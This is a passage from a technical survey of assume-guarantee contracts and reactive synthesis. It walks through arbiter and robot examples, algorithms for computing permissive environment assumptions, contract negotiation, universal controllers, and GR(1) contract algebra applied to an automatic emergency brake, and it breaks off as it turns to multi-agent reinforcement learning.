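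One way to handle a faulty partner is to watch what it does and adapt. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) consider a cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, provided every door opens infinitely often. If one door jams, a robot following an ordinary GR(1) strategy may stop cleaning altogether. Krishna and colleagues instead compute in advance, for every subset of the doors, a strategy by which the robot visits as many rooms as possible if only those doors keep opening. None of these strategies may block a door, a restriction that Majumdar and colleagues also impose.

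While the robot is running, a monitor for each door estimates whether the door will keep opening. No finite observation can determine this, so the monitor outputs a number between 0 and 1. At each step the robot picks one of the stored strategies at random, with probabilities based on these numbers. Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the robot eventually settles on the right strategy. Finding it can take exponential time in theory, but took at most a few hundred steps in their benchmarks.

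The proof assumes that the robot's behavior doesn't affect which doors keep opening, as long as the robot blocks none of them, and that the time between openings stays bounded. These assumptions are plausible for a jammed door and for many software faults. They exclude a partner that reacts strategically, such as one that opens a door only when the robot is too far away to use it.

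## An arbiter with two clients: computing what the partners must promise

The scheduler's designer had the driver's full specification and only had to decide which half to rely on. Often a designer has no such specification, and a synthesis tool reports that no component can meet the requirements, frequently because the designer forgot to assume something about the environment. Several algorithms can now compute the missing assumption.

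### A specification that no arbiter can meet

An arbiter shares one resource, such as a printer, between two clients. Client i asks for it by switching a signal rᵢ on, and gives it back by switching rᵢ off. The arbiter answers with a signal gᵢ, which is on while client i has the resource. All four signals start off. In a standard benchmark, which comes from a 2006 paper by Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar, the arbiter must satisfy these formulas for both clients:

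- □¬(g₁ ∧ g₂): the clients never have the resource at the same time;
- □((rᵢ ↔ gᵢ) → (gᵢ ↔ ○gᵢ)): the arbiter changes gᵢ only when it differs from rᵢ, so it cannot take the resource from a client that still wants it;
- □(rᵢ ∧ ¬gᵢ → ◇gᵢ): the arbiter eventually grants every request;
- □(¬rᵢ ∧ gᵢ → ◇¬gᵢ): once a client gives the resource back, the arbiter eventually ends the grant.

If both clients make requests at once and never release what they are granted, no arbiter can serve them both. An arbiter that grants nothing serves neither client. Once an arbiter grants one request, it can neither withdraw that grant nor make another, so the second client waits forever.

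Clients that withdraw their requests too soon can cause the same failure. Suppose both clients send a request and withdraw it one step later. The arbiter can grant at most one request in that step. The other client's request and grant signals are then both off, so the arbiter has to leave that grant off, and the request stays unanswered unless the client sends it again.

The usual remedy is an assumption written by hand. For each client it reads

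¬rᵢ ∧ □(¬(rᵢ ↔ gᵢ) → (rᵢ ↔ ○rᵢ)) ∧ □(rᵢ ∧ gᵢ → ◇¬rᵢ).

The client starts without a request, leaves its signal alone while it waits for the arbiter to react, and eventually gives the resource back.

### Why a good assumption is hard to write

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start from a specification Φ that no system can meet and look for an assumption Ψ that makes Ψ → Φ realisable. They met the problem while specifying real hardware. In a simplified version of one of their designs, the environment sends the signals req and cancel, the system answers with grant, and the specification is

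□(req → ○◇grant) ∧ □(cancel ∨ grant → ○¬grant).

If the environment always sends cancel, grant stays off forever. The assumption □¬cancel rules this out, but a system built on it could ignore cancel altogether. The assumption □◇¬cancel also works, but it constrains the environment even when there are no requests.

The natural next attempt, □(req → ◇¬cancel), fails because the system has to choose its output in each step before it reads the input. The environment sends a request without cancel, which satisfies the assumption immediately. If the system does not grant the request in the next step, the environment sends cancel from then on. If the system grants it, the environment sends another request without cancel in that same step, then sends cancel forever. The system cannot grant twice in a row, and cancel blocks every later grant. Moving the promise one step later, to □(req → ○◇¬cancel),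 is enough.

There may be several weakest assumptions that work, so asking for the weakest may not identify a single one. Suppose the system must either keep a signal on until input a arrives, or keep it off until input b arrives. Assuming that a will arrive is enough, and so is assuming that b will. Assuming only that one of them will arrive is not enough, because that does not determine whether the signal should be on or off.

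### Forbidding some moves and requiring others

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore compute the assumption from the game graph, in which the system and the environment take turns and each edge is a move. They put conditions only on the environment's edges, so the system cannot break the assumption.

The algorithm begins with safety. Let W be the set of vertices from which the system and the environment together could still satisfy Φ, written ⟨⟨system, environment⟩⟩Φ as in the aircraft case. The algorithm forbids every environment move that leaves W. This step takes polynomial time.

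Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the result is the smallest set of forbidden moves that makes the safety part of Φ achievable and rules out no move that the safety part still allows. To see why the second condition matters, suppose an output must come on one step after every input but may never be on twice in a row. These rules clash if an input arrives while the output is on, which corresponds to two environment moves in the game graph. Forbidding either move alone would make the specification achievable, but one of the two choices would prevent the output from ever coming on. The algorithm forbids both moves, which gives the natural assumption that no input arrives while the output is on, as long as the system has kept its own rules.

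The algorithm then adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining environment moves, called *fair edges*. If a run visits the start of a fair edge infinitely often, the environment must take that edge infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair edges is NP-hard, even for goals of the form □◇B. In the proof, picking one fair edge for each variable of a logical formula corresponds to choosing truth values that satisfy the formula.

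A set from which no edge can be removed is easier to find than the smallest set. The algorithm starts with every environment edge as a fair edge and removes them one at a time as long as the system can still win. To test a set, it replaces the environment's choice at each state where a fair edge starts with a random choice that gives every fair edge from that state a positive probability. If a play visits the state infinitely often, it takes each of those edges infinitely often with probability 1. The system therefore wins the random game with probability 1 exactly when it wins the original game under the fairness assumption. For goals of the form □◇B or ◇□B, the whole search takes polynomial time. The set it finds depends on the order in which edges are removed, so it may not be the smallest.

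For the request example, this method produced an assumption that the researchers could draw as an automaton but could not write as a temporal formula. The assumption was not the weakest possible, but a synthesis tool built a working system from it.

### Sufficient, implementable, permissive

Counting edges is a doubtful measure of how little an assumption asks, especially if the environment is another component with its own goal. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, replace it by three requirements. For a system with goal Φ, an assumption Ψ is

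- *sufficient* if, from every vertex in W, the system has a strategy that achieves Φ against every environment strategy that always keeps Ψ;
- *implementable* if the environment can keep Ψ from every vertex whatever the system does, as the guideline in the scheduler case requires;
- *permissive* if every run that satisfies Φ also satisfies Ψ.

A two-vertex graph is enough to violate each of them. The environment controls p, where it can stay or leave for q. The system controls q, where it can stay or return to p. The system's goal is ◇□p, meaning the run must eventually stay in p forever.

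| Assumption | Sufficient | Implementable | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the run visits p infinitely often, the environment chooses to stay there infinitely often | no | yes | yes |
| ◇□p, the goal itself | yes | no | yes |
| The environment never leaves p | yes | yes | no |
| The environment leaves p only finitely often | yes | yes | yes |

The assumption in the top row is a fair edge of the kind used in 2008. It fails because the environment can alternate between staying and leaving. The goal itself is useless as an assumption because the system can make it false by remaining in q, like the idle scheduler. The assumption "never leaves" rules out runs in which the environment leaves once, comes back and stays, even though the system succeeds in them.

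An assumption that rules out a few successful runs still lets the system win, but it can stop the other player from reaching its own goal. In an example from Anand and colleagues, player 0 wants the run to settle in the vertices v₁ and v₂, and player 1 wants it to settle in v₁ alone. Staying in v₁ forever satisfies both. For player 0, the older method computes the assumption that if the run visits v₁ infinitely often, player 1 takes a certain edge out of v₁ infinitely often. This assumption is sufficient and implementable, but it forbids player 1 from staying in v₁ forever. Player 1 therefore cannot both keep the assumption and reach its own goal, even with player 0's full help. If player 0 instead assumes that player 1 takes a certain other edge only finitely often, and player 1 makes a similar assumption about player 0, both can keep their promises and reach their goals.

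### Three templates

Anand and colleagues prove that assumptions with all three properties always exist, and that three simple templates are enough to build them:

- *unsafe edges*, which the environment never takes;
- *co-live edges*, which it takes only finitely often;
- *live groups*, which are sets of edges such that, if the run visits the start of any of them infinitely often, the environment takes at least one edge in the set infinitely often.

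The unsafe edges are the forbidden moves from the 2008 work. A live group generalises a fair edge. If two environment edges both lead towards the goal, requiring each of them to recur would exclude a successful run that always uses the same one. A live group containing both edges requires only that at least one of them recurs.

For a goal □◇U, the algorithm finds the live groups by working outwards from U. It adds all the vertices from which the system can force a visit without help. Then it finds the environment vertices from which one helpful move leads into the set found so far, and these moves form a live group. It adds the new vertices and repeats. Because it first adds the vertices that need no help, the assumption does not constrain the environment at vertices where every move leads to the goal anyway.

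General goals need a *parity game*. Each vertex has a numerical priority, and the system wins a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Any temporal formula can be translated into such a game, though the graph may become much larger.

1. Compute W, declare the environment's edges out of W unsafe, and discard everything outside W.
2. Take the highest remaining priority d. If d is odd, a winning run can visit it only finitely often. Find the vertices from which the players together can win without it, and declare the environment's edges that lead away from them co-live.
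3. If d is even, find the vertices from which the players together can visit d infinitely often. For each odd priority i below d, add live groups that apply only if i recurs, and that lead the run to a higher even priority.
4. Repeat with the vertices from which a win has to do without d.

For a graph with n vertices this takes O(n⁴) time, whereas the 2008 problem of finding the fewest fair edges is NP-hard. Anand and colleagues avoid this hardness by seeking a permissive assumption instead of the smallest one. They can read it off from a game in which both sides cooperate, and such games are much easier to solve.

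They compared their tool, SImPA, with GIST, which implements the 2008 approach, on 230 parity games from the benchmarks of SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools. They wrote their own version of GIST because the original was no longer available, and they let it stop earlier than the original would.

| | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time, with time-outs counted as one hour | 64.8 s | 1,079 s |
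| Mean time on games it finished | 64.8 s | 209.2 s |
| Time-outs after one hour | 0 | 59 |
| Games without a sufficient assumption | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster on every game. The 20 failures in the last row were expected, because GIST cannot express co-live edges or groups.

### What the clients have to promise

Anand and colleagues treat the arbiter's two clients as one environment player. The vertices of the game record the four signals and the pending requests, and the arbiter wins if the run returns infinitely often to a vertex without pending requests. The arbiter and the clients can achieve this together from every vertex, so there are no unsafe edges. SImPA took 0.01 seconds and found only live groups.

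One of them applies when client 2 has the resource and client 1 is waiting. If the run keeps returning to this situation, client 2 must at some point give the resource back while client 1's request still stands. This is similar to the handwritten assumption but weaker, since client 1 must not withdraw its request while waiting under the handwritten one. Here it may withdraw and ask again any number of times, provided the clients eventually make the required move.

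GIST took 6.44 seconds and returned two fair edges. Some successful runs use neither edge infinitely often, so its assumption is not permissive. Anand and colleagues report that every permissive assumption for this arbiter needs groups.

The older, handwritten formula still has one advantage in that it consists of a separate promise for each client, involving only that client's signals and the arbiter's answer to them. The computed promise covers a move the two clients make together. If different firms supply the clients, someone still has to split that promise between them, and a split that each client can honour alone may well be close to the handwritten formula.

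### Exchanging promises

A component can rely on a computed assumption only if its partner can fulfil that assumption alongside the partner's own task. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, let two components negotiate. Their example is a pen factory with two robots. To carry raw material from a cell B₃ to a machine at A₁, robot 1 must visit both infinitely often. If it does, robot 2 must visit B₃ and C₁ infinitely often to supply the erasers. Robot 1 needs an assumption about robot 2, because robot 2 might block it by parking in B₃.

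In the first round, robot 1's designers compute the assumption that robot 2 always eventually leaves B₃. Robot 2's designers add it to their own goal and solve their game again. The result may contain a new assumption about robot 1, which goes back to robot 1's designers, and so on. At the end, robot 1 goes to A₁ while robot 2 is at B₃, and enters B₃ only when robot 2 lets it, as robot 2's new goal requires. Each side has to reveal only what it needs from the other, not its own goal.

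The contract has an assumption Aᵢ and a guarantee Gᵢ for each component i. Each guarantee must imply the other component's assumption. The usual further requirement, Aᵢ → (Gᵢ ∧ Φᵢ), is not safe for liveness, as with the two processes that promised to set c and d to 1. Anand and colleagues require instead that each component can enforce

Gᵢ ∧ (Aᵢ → Φᵢ).

Each component must now satisfy its guarantee unconditionally, so both guarantees hold. They imply both assumptions, which in turn imply both goals. Abadi and Lamport avoided the same circular reasoning by allowing only safety properties as assumptions, which would exclude robot 2's promise to keep leaving B₃.

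Unconditional guarantees lose no solutions, at least for two components that both see the whole game. Anand and colleagues prove that the negotiation always ends, and that it finds a contract whenever some pair of strategies meets both goals. Permissiveness makes this possible, because no round discards a joint solution that a later round might need. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game graph, but that graph has a vertex for every combination of the robots' positions. On robot planning benchmarks, their prototype, CoSMo, outperformed the best existing tool.

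The negotiation gives each robot a *strategy template* instead of a single strategy. The three kinds of edge condition now apply to the robot's own moves, and the robot may use any strategy that satisfies them. An ordinary synthesis tool might make robot 1 repeat one fixed route between A₁ and B₃. The template requires only that the robot keep making progress towards the next target, through any suitable neighbouring cell. If something blocks A₁ for a while, the robot can keep visiting B₃ until the way is clear. If the factory later adds a third target, the designers can compute a template for that goal alone and combine it with the old one, unless the conditions conflict. Weak co-synthesis, by contrast, fixes one pair of strategies that need only work with each other, like those of the two processes that take strict turns in the critical section.

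*Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to limited batteries by marking each move with the least energy that makes it safe.

### Moving at the same time

All these templates assume that the components take turns, but robots that share a floor can move at the same time. In *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026) study two robots that step clockwise or anticlockwise round a small grid, both moving at once. One robot has to reach a green cell alone. If it picks its steps by a fixed rule, the other robot can always stop it, just as the wind could have spoilt any fixed choice by the two crews at equal height. If it picks at random, it succeeds with probability 1.

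A template for randomised strategies has to constrain probabilities, because a useful move may never be tried even if it has positive probability at every visit. If a robot tries the move with probability 1/2 at the first opportunity, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, there is a chance of about 29 per cent that it never tries it. With 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it eventually tries the move with probability 1, because these probabilities have an infinite sum. The new live groups therefore require the probabilities of the useful moves to add up to infinity over the run, and the new co-live condition requires those of the harmful moves to have a finite sum.

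Simultaneous play weakens the guarantee, which now holds with probability 1 instead of in every run. The templates cover safety goals and goals of the forms □◇B and ◇□B, but not parity goals in general. Only the safety templates still contain every winning strategy. The tool is also noticeably slower than the one for turn-based games. Anand and colleagues attribute this to both the programming language and the harder problem.

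They tested how often templates conflict on four games with at least 20 states each, converted from turn-based SYNTCOMP games. They added up to three random goals to each game's original goal, with 100 draws for every setting. With one added goal, and both goals of the form □◇B, at most 36 per cent of the combinations conflicted. Conflicts were more common with more goals and with goals of the form ◇□B. A conflict does not prove that the goals are incompatible, since the templates may have left out a strategy that satisfies them all.

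### Controllers for a partner nobody has met

Negotiation requires a known partner, or at least one whose designers will answer. In *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) build a component, the controller, before its partner, the plant, is known. They synthesize this *universal controller* from the specification alone. Each of its possible outputs has a condition on the plant, called a *prophecy*, that describes exactly the plants for which that output is safe.

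In the example, the controller must output the same bit as the plant at each step until the environment signals the end of the task. It has to choose before it sees the plant's bit, so no single controller works with every plant. The universal controller lists both outputs, each with a condition: 1 if the plant is about to output 1, and 0 if it is about to output 0. Once engineers have a model of the real plant, an algorithm checks the conditions against it and keeps the outputs whose conditions hold.

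Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that this yields a correct controller for every plant that has one, and that the universal controller includes every correct choice. The total time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification and linear in the size of the plant, the same as for ordinary synthesis. The method saves time when the plant has a great deal of behaviour that the specification never mentions. In tests with a robot that had to avoid another robot in a maze, the standard method soon became too slow as the maze grew, while the new tool, UNICON, scaled well. On 68 SYNTCOMP problems with small plants, the two methods performed about equally.

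When the plant changes, the engineers only have to check the conditions again. If no output passes, the failed conditions show which property of the plant is responsible. But the method handles only safety goals, and it needs a complete model of the plant's behaviour, not just a promise about it. An arbiter built this way would need the clients' programs, whereas live groups let it work with any clients that satisfy them.

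The exact conditions are tree automata, which take a lot of computation to check and are hard to read. A follow-up paper, *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025), replaces them with short formulas learned from a few sample plants. In its example, a controller assigns tasks to two processors and must never give one to a busy processor. From a plant that accurately reports when a processor is busy, the algorithm learned the obvious condition: assign a task only to a processor that is not reporting busy. An ordinary synthesis tool would typically have produced a controller that alternates between the processors, which works only if every task takes one step.

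The learned condition fails with a plant that reports a processor as busy only after it is overloaded. The tool therefore checks each finished controller against the actual plant, and if the check fails, it learns again with that plant added to the samples. The guarantee for a new partner depends on this check, because conditions learned from earlier partners may not hold for the new one.

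## Automatic emergency braking: contracts between a supervisor, a vehicle and a sensor model

Anand and colleagues' tools compute promises from a game graph. Engineers who assemble a car from suppliers' parts more often start with a data sheet for each part, which lists what the part needs and what it delivers. From these they want to work out what the assembled parts will need and deliver together and, if one part is missing, what specification it must meet.

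In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) worked through both questions for an automatic emergency brake. They adapted the example from *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, in which Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) built a filter that lowers a driving program's chosen speed when a pedestrian or a red light is near.

### Three data sheets

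The model advances in one-second steps. Let d be the measured distance to an obstacle in metres, u the speed in metres per second that the supervisor commands, and v the car's actual speed in the same units. Two signals, "urgent" and "warning", depend on d, and the road is *clear* when both are off. A third component, the sensor model, predicts the clearance z one second ahead.

| Component | Relies on | Promises |
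|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: reads d and the signals, sets u and a mode (moving, decelerating or stopped) | d starts between 20 and 30 and never exceeds 30; urgent is on up to 10 m, warning from there to 15 m, neither beyond; the road is clear infinitely often | The next mode is stopped after "urgent", decelerating after "warning" unless the car has already stopped, and otherwise moving; u lies between d/10 and d/5 on a clear road; the car is in moving mode infinitely often |
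| Vehicle: reads u and the mode, produces v | u lies between 0 and 6; it is 0 if the next mode is stopped, at most 3 if decelerating, at least 2 if moving; moving mode recurs | v is never negative, and at the next step it is within 0.5 of u |
| Clearance prediction: reads d and v, produces z | Nothing | The next z is d minus the next v |

Only the 10 m and 15 m thresholds come from Zhang and colleagues. The other numbers are illustrative, including the top speed of 6 m/s (about 22 km/h).

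Zhang and colleagues assumed that "urgent" and "warning" are each off infinitely often. Both assumptions can hold on a road that alternates between the two signals and is never clear, so Narter and colleagues instead assume that clear moments recur.

They also set a target for the whole car:

□(○v ≤ d − 1) ∧ □◇(clear ∧ ○v ≥ 1.5).

The first half keeps a 1 m margin, because a car that covers at most d − 1 metres in the next second stays at least 1 m from where the obstacle was. The second half rules out a car that is safe because it never moves.

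### Refinement, composition and quotient

In the algebra behind the method, a contract C = (A, G) is a pair of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour records the value of every variable over time. A contains the behaviours that satisfy the assumption, and G contains those that satisfy the guarantee. This is the implication E ⇒ M from the lift, written with sets. The formulas below suppose that G already includes every behaviour outside A, and ¬X stands for all conceivable behaviours outside X.

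- *Refinement.* C ≤ C′ if A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. The refined contract C assumes no more and promises no less, so a part built to C can replace a part built to C′.
- *Composition.* C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂). This is the contract of the two parts together.
- *Quotient.* C/C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)). This is the contract of the part that is still missing when the goal is C and the partner has contract C′.

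Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, derive the composition formula from a principle they trace to Abadi and Lamport. The composition is the smallest contract, in the order ≤, that satisfies two conditions. First, if one part meets C₁ and another meets C₂, the two together meet the composition. Second, in every environment the composition allows, each part combined with that environment satisfies the other part's assumptions.

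The quotient is the largest, meaning least demanding, contract X such that C′ ∥ X ≤ C. A part therefore works with the given partner exactly when its contract refines the quotient. The formula also gives the specification for ordering the missing part. The part may rely on the system's assumption A and the partner's guarantee G′, and it must deliver the system's goal G and the partner's assumption A′.

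The duty to deliver A′ is easy to forget. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated warehouse robot that lacks a controller for its speed and turning rate. The robot must reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m away from a worker who crosses its path. Its perception unit reports people's positions accurately only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. A requirement that describes only the mission allows a controller that turns too fast. Tests with idealised stand-ins for the other parts cannot catch this mistake, because the stand-ins make no assumptions that the controller could violate. The quotient includes the turning limit automatically.

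### What the assembled brake needs from the road

Narter and colleagues first combined the supervisor with the vehicle. The vehicle relies on a command of at least 2 m/s in moving mode. Whoever buys the combined system cannot set u, so this condition has to become one about d. On a clear road the supervisor may choose any u between d/10 and d/5, and all of these are at least 2 only if d ≥ 20. The combined contract therefore has a new assumption:

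□(clear → d ≥ 20).

Neither data sheet contains the new assumption. Since the road is also clear whenever d exceeds 15, the two conditions together mean that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 m away. Real obstacles pass through that zone, so a designer should treat the assumption as evidence of a fault in the interface. The assumption would be unnecessary if the supervisor guaranteed never to command less than 2 m/s on a clear road. The supervisor can easily guarantee this because 2 m/s is within its permitted range everywhere in the zone.

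The guarantee also has to lose u. If u lies between d/10 and d/5 and the car's speed is within 0.5 of u, then the speed lies between d/10 − 0.5 and d/5 + 0.5. Adding the clearance prediction gives, on a clear road,

4d/5 − 0.5 ≤ ○z ≤ 9d/10 + 0.5.

With an obstacle at 20 m, the predicted clearance is between 15.5 and 18.5 m. When "urgent" is on, the predicted clearance is between d − 0.5 and d.

### What a missing supervisor must do

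Now suppose that the vehicle is fixed and nobody has built the supervisor. The target requires ○v ≤ d − 1. The supervisor controls only u, and the vehicle promises only that ○v ≤ u + 0.5. The target is therefore certain to hold if and only if the worst case satisfies it:

u + 0.5 ≤ d − 1, that is, u ≤ d − 1.5.

At d = 1.5 this leaves u ≤ 0. The vehicle accepts no negative command, so the supervisor has to command a stop (u = 0). If d is smaller, even a stop command is not enough, because the car may still creep forward at 0.5 m/s and end up within 1 m of the obstacle. No supervisor could then meet the target contract, so the contract assumes d ≥ 1.5 from the outset.

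The quotient also contains the vehicle's own conditions on u and requires u ≥ 2 at infinitely many clear moments. A command of 2 ensures a speed of at least 1.5, which is the progress the target requires.

Narter and colleagues confirmed by computer that the original supervisor refines the quotient. The supervisor is much more cautious than it needs to be, since at 10 m it commands a stop, whereas the quotient would allow 6 m/s. However, the quotient is only as strict as the target it is derived from, and this target covers only the next second.

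### Hiding a variable that changes over time

Each of these results came from removing a variable. The buyer of the combined system never sees u, and the builder of the missing supervisor can affect v only through u. A contract that still mentioned such variables would be hard to use and would grow with every further operation.

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) is a tool built on this idea. When it removes a variable, a requirement has to hold for *every* value the hidden variable might take, as when every u between d/10 and d/5 had to be at least 2. A promise has to cover every outcome that *some* hidden value allows, as when the range of u became a range of v. Pacti can return a simpler contract than the exact one, as long as it errs in the safe direction. A slightly loose composition is still true of the assembled system, and a slightly strict quotient still describes a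 part that will work.

The first version of Pacti handled linear inequalities without time. With time, a hidden variable has infinitely many values, one per step, and it can arrange them to cause trouble. Suppose a hidden signal p comes on infinitely often, and the requirement is that p and a visible signal s are on together infinitely often. What must s do, whatever p does? It is not enough for s to come on infinitely often, since p might come on only while s is off. In the end s has to stay on for ever:

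∀p (□◇p ⇒ □◇(p ∧ s)) is equivalent to ◇□s.

Exact methods do such calculations on automata. Removing a variable from a requirement requires building an automaton for the requirement's negation, which can be exponentially large, and temporal logic cannot always express the resulting requirement.

Narter and colleagues restrict the formulas instead. In a GR(1) contract, both the assumption and the guarantee have the form

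φ₀ ∧ □φ ∧ □◇φ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇φₙ,

with an initial condition, an invariant and any number of recurring conditions. (Majumdar and colleagues' robots used the recurring part alone.) Each φ may look only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method can then treat "u now" and "u at the next step" as two separate variables with one value each, which turns a question about infinite traces into a finite formula. The solver Z3 removes the hidden variables from that. The answer is again a GR(1) contract, so engineers can read it and feed it into the next operation. The extended Pacti refuses to compose two parts that feed each other if either relies on an assumption about what it receives from the other, which keeps out the circular promises of the copying processes.

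The method loses precision, partly because formulas such as ◇□s fall outside GR(1). It also deals with each condition separately, over a short window that starts at the current step. Suppose a hidden signal p starts on and afterwards always equals the value that a visible signal q had one step earlier. Requiring another visible signal s to always equal p then means that s must start on and afterwards copy q with a delay of one step. This rule fits GR(1), but the window does not include the previous step, so the method returns "false", a condition that nothing satisfies. Short windows also miss contradictions that take many steps to appear. For example, a quantity that is never negative and falls by at least 1 at every step can exist over any finite window, but not forever.

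For the warehouse robot, Damera and colleagues instead used a quotient that keeps the variables the controller cannot observe. An engineer rewrites it by hand in terms of observable signals, allowing for every measurement error, and the software checks that the rewritten contract refines the quotient. This takes more human work but lets the engineer choose how to remove the variables.

### What the tests found

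Computing the two contracts for the brake took 0.93 seconds, about half of it spent removing variables. Real-valued variables such as speeds were generally easy to remove. Tests with eight hidden real-valued variables took at most 0.71 seconds, whereas a test with eight hidden on-off signals exceeded the 600-second limit.

Narter and colleagues measured how much precision the method loses by solving 8,000 small random problems, each as a requirement and as a promise. They compared the answers with exact ones on 1,764 repeating traces. None of the 16,000 answers erred in the unsafe direction. Excluding trivial problems, the promises were exact in 78.6 per cent of cases and the requirements in only 35.3 per cent. Of these problems, the requirements were exact in 89.7 per cent of those where the hidden variables could respond to any visible trace without breaking their own rules, and in 0.3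 per cent of the rest. Random formulas do not represent engineering contracts well, so these figures show where the method loses precision rather than how much a typical user would lose.

They also compared the method with Spot, a library for automata, which gives exact answers.

| Recurring conditions in the requirement | Hidden signals | Window method | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 s | 0.003 s |
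| 4 | 2 | 0.19 s | 1.1 s |
| 5 | 2 | 0.23 s | 62 s |
| 6 | 2 | 0.28 s | over 300 s |
| 1 | 4 | 0.71 s | 0.09 s |
| 1 | 6 | 20 s | 0.90 s |
| 1 | 7 | 137 s | 7.8 s |

With five recurring conditions, the automaton for the opposite property had 122,254 states. Narter and colleagues designed this set of problems to strain Spot, after it did better on every small problem they tried first. The window method's answer was safe but not exact in all 15 problems where they compared the answers in full. Automata are probably the better choice for an engineer with few recurring conditions and many hidden signals, provided an automaton is an acceptable answer. An automaton cannot serve as a contract for the next operation without a further translation, which Narter and colleagues did not attempt.

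### Two components that some environment can save

The new assumption about obstacles at 20 m follows an idea from *interface automata*, which Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2001. An interface automaton describes the order in which a component accepts inputs and produces outputs. If it does not accept an input at some point, it assumes that the input will not arrive then.

Henzinger, in *Interface-based Design 4*, gives the example of a component that sends a client's messages over a channel. If the channel confirms a message, the component reports "ok". If the channel refuses, the component tries once more, and after a second refusal it reports "fail". The client hands over a message and then accepts only "ok". Together, they can therefore reach an error state in which the component reports "fail" and the client cannot receive it.

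Under de Alfaro and Henzinger's rule, two components are compatible if *some* environment lets them work together. This pair is compatible because a channel that never refuses twice in a row keeps it out of the error state, though a more cautious rule would reject it. The combined interface then includes that condition as an assumption. To find it, one solves a game in which the environment tries to avoid the error states, using the same backward calculation as for the two aircraft. The supervisor and the vehicle are also compatible, because they work together on a road where no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 m away.

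Contracts in the form used here, with the assumption and the guarantee as separate sets, came from work on embedded systems. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) set out a general model for a European research project. The model was meant to cover timing and other non-functional requirements as well as what a component computes. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues then derived the common properties of contract and interface theories from one abstract definition in *Contracts for System Design* (2018). The defining property of the quotient was clear, but according to *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume Guarantee Contracts*, nobody had a closed formula for the quotient before that work.

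### What the contracts leave open

The algebra compares sets of behaviours without checking whether a component could produce them. For example, a supervisor contract might guarantee □(u = ○d/10), meaning that the speed always equals a tenth of the distance one second later. This is a proper GR(1) contract, and engineers can compose it or compute quotients with it. But no supervisor can satisfy it if the environment picks the next distance after the supervisor picks u. Only solving the game from the first section shows that the contract is unrealisable. Zhang and colleagues solved a game for their filter with the synthesis tool TuLiP. An engineer who has computed a quotient must still do the same or find an existing part that refines it.

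The braking contracts also treat d as a free input from the environment, although on a road the car's own speed changes it. If the obstacle stands still 7.5 m ahead, the quotient allows a command of 6, so the car may travel at 6.5 m/s and be 1 m from the obstacle a second later. The margin is intact, but the contract assumes a distance of at least 1.5 m. The supervisor has made its own assumption false, as the idle scheduler did, and from then on the contract requires nothing of it.

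The original supervisor, which stops at 10 m, would avoid this run, but the vehicle's contract allows a stopped car to creep at 0.5 m/s indefinitely. After 18 seconds, a car creeping at that speed would also be 1 m from the obstacle. The model assumes that the road eventually clears but sets no deadline. A vehicle contract whose error shrinks to zero under a stop command would remove the problem, and so would a model that connects d to v. Narter and colleagues say that their clearance bounds do not describe exact physical dynamics.

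Other assumptions concern the road and the sensors. The vehicle may have to slow from 6.5 to 0.5 m/s within a second, which tyres can manage on dry asphalt but not on ice. The signals must come on at exactly the right distances, which requires the sensors to detect the pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on one-tenth-scale cars in a 7 by 3 m laboratory, with a simulated neighbourhood projected on the floor. The cars stopped for pedestrians and red lights as intended. But the simulator supplied the positions of both, and the setup had no camera-based perception, so the tests could not measure how often a real car would misjudge d.

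More test runs would not settle whether a component meets its contract either, because the contract covers every run the component can produce. A sample can at best bound the probability of a violation under the test conditions, as Damera and colleagues do for the warehouse robot. They count a failure against a component only if its assumption had held at every moment until then, a rule similar to Abadi and Lamport's E ⊳ M.

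## Teams of learned agents: promises that are trained, shielded or monitored

Apart from the pilots, every component so far had a strategy that a person wrote or a tool constructed, and a proof could cover it. In *reinforcement learning*, a component tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The resulting strategy, called a *policy*, is a table or neural network whose numbers nobody chose. A proof about the policy would have to cover all those numbers, and further training would change them.

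Engineers can still measure how often the policy succeeds, which makes the guarantee a probability. Or they can leave the policy unchanged and add a small program that checks each action before it takes effect.

### A knight, a rook and a king

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) rely on measurement. Their running example is a maze shared by a knight, a rook and a king, each moving as in chess. Pressure plates open gates of the same colour, and some gates stay open only while pieces occupy two plates at once. The team succeeds when the king reaches a throne, which it cannot do without the others. One move in five sends the piece to a random neighbouring cell instead, and some cells contain lava, which disables a piece.

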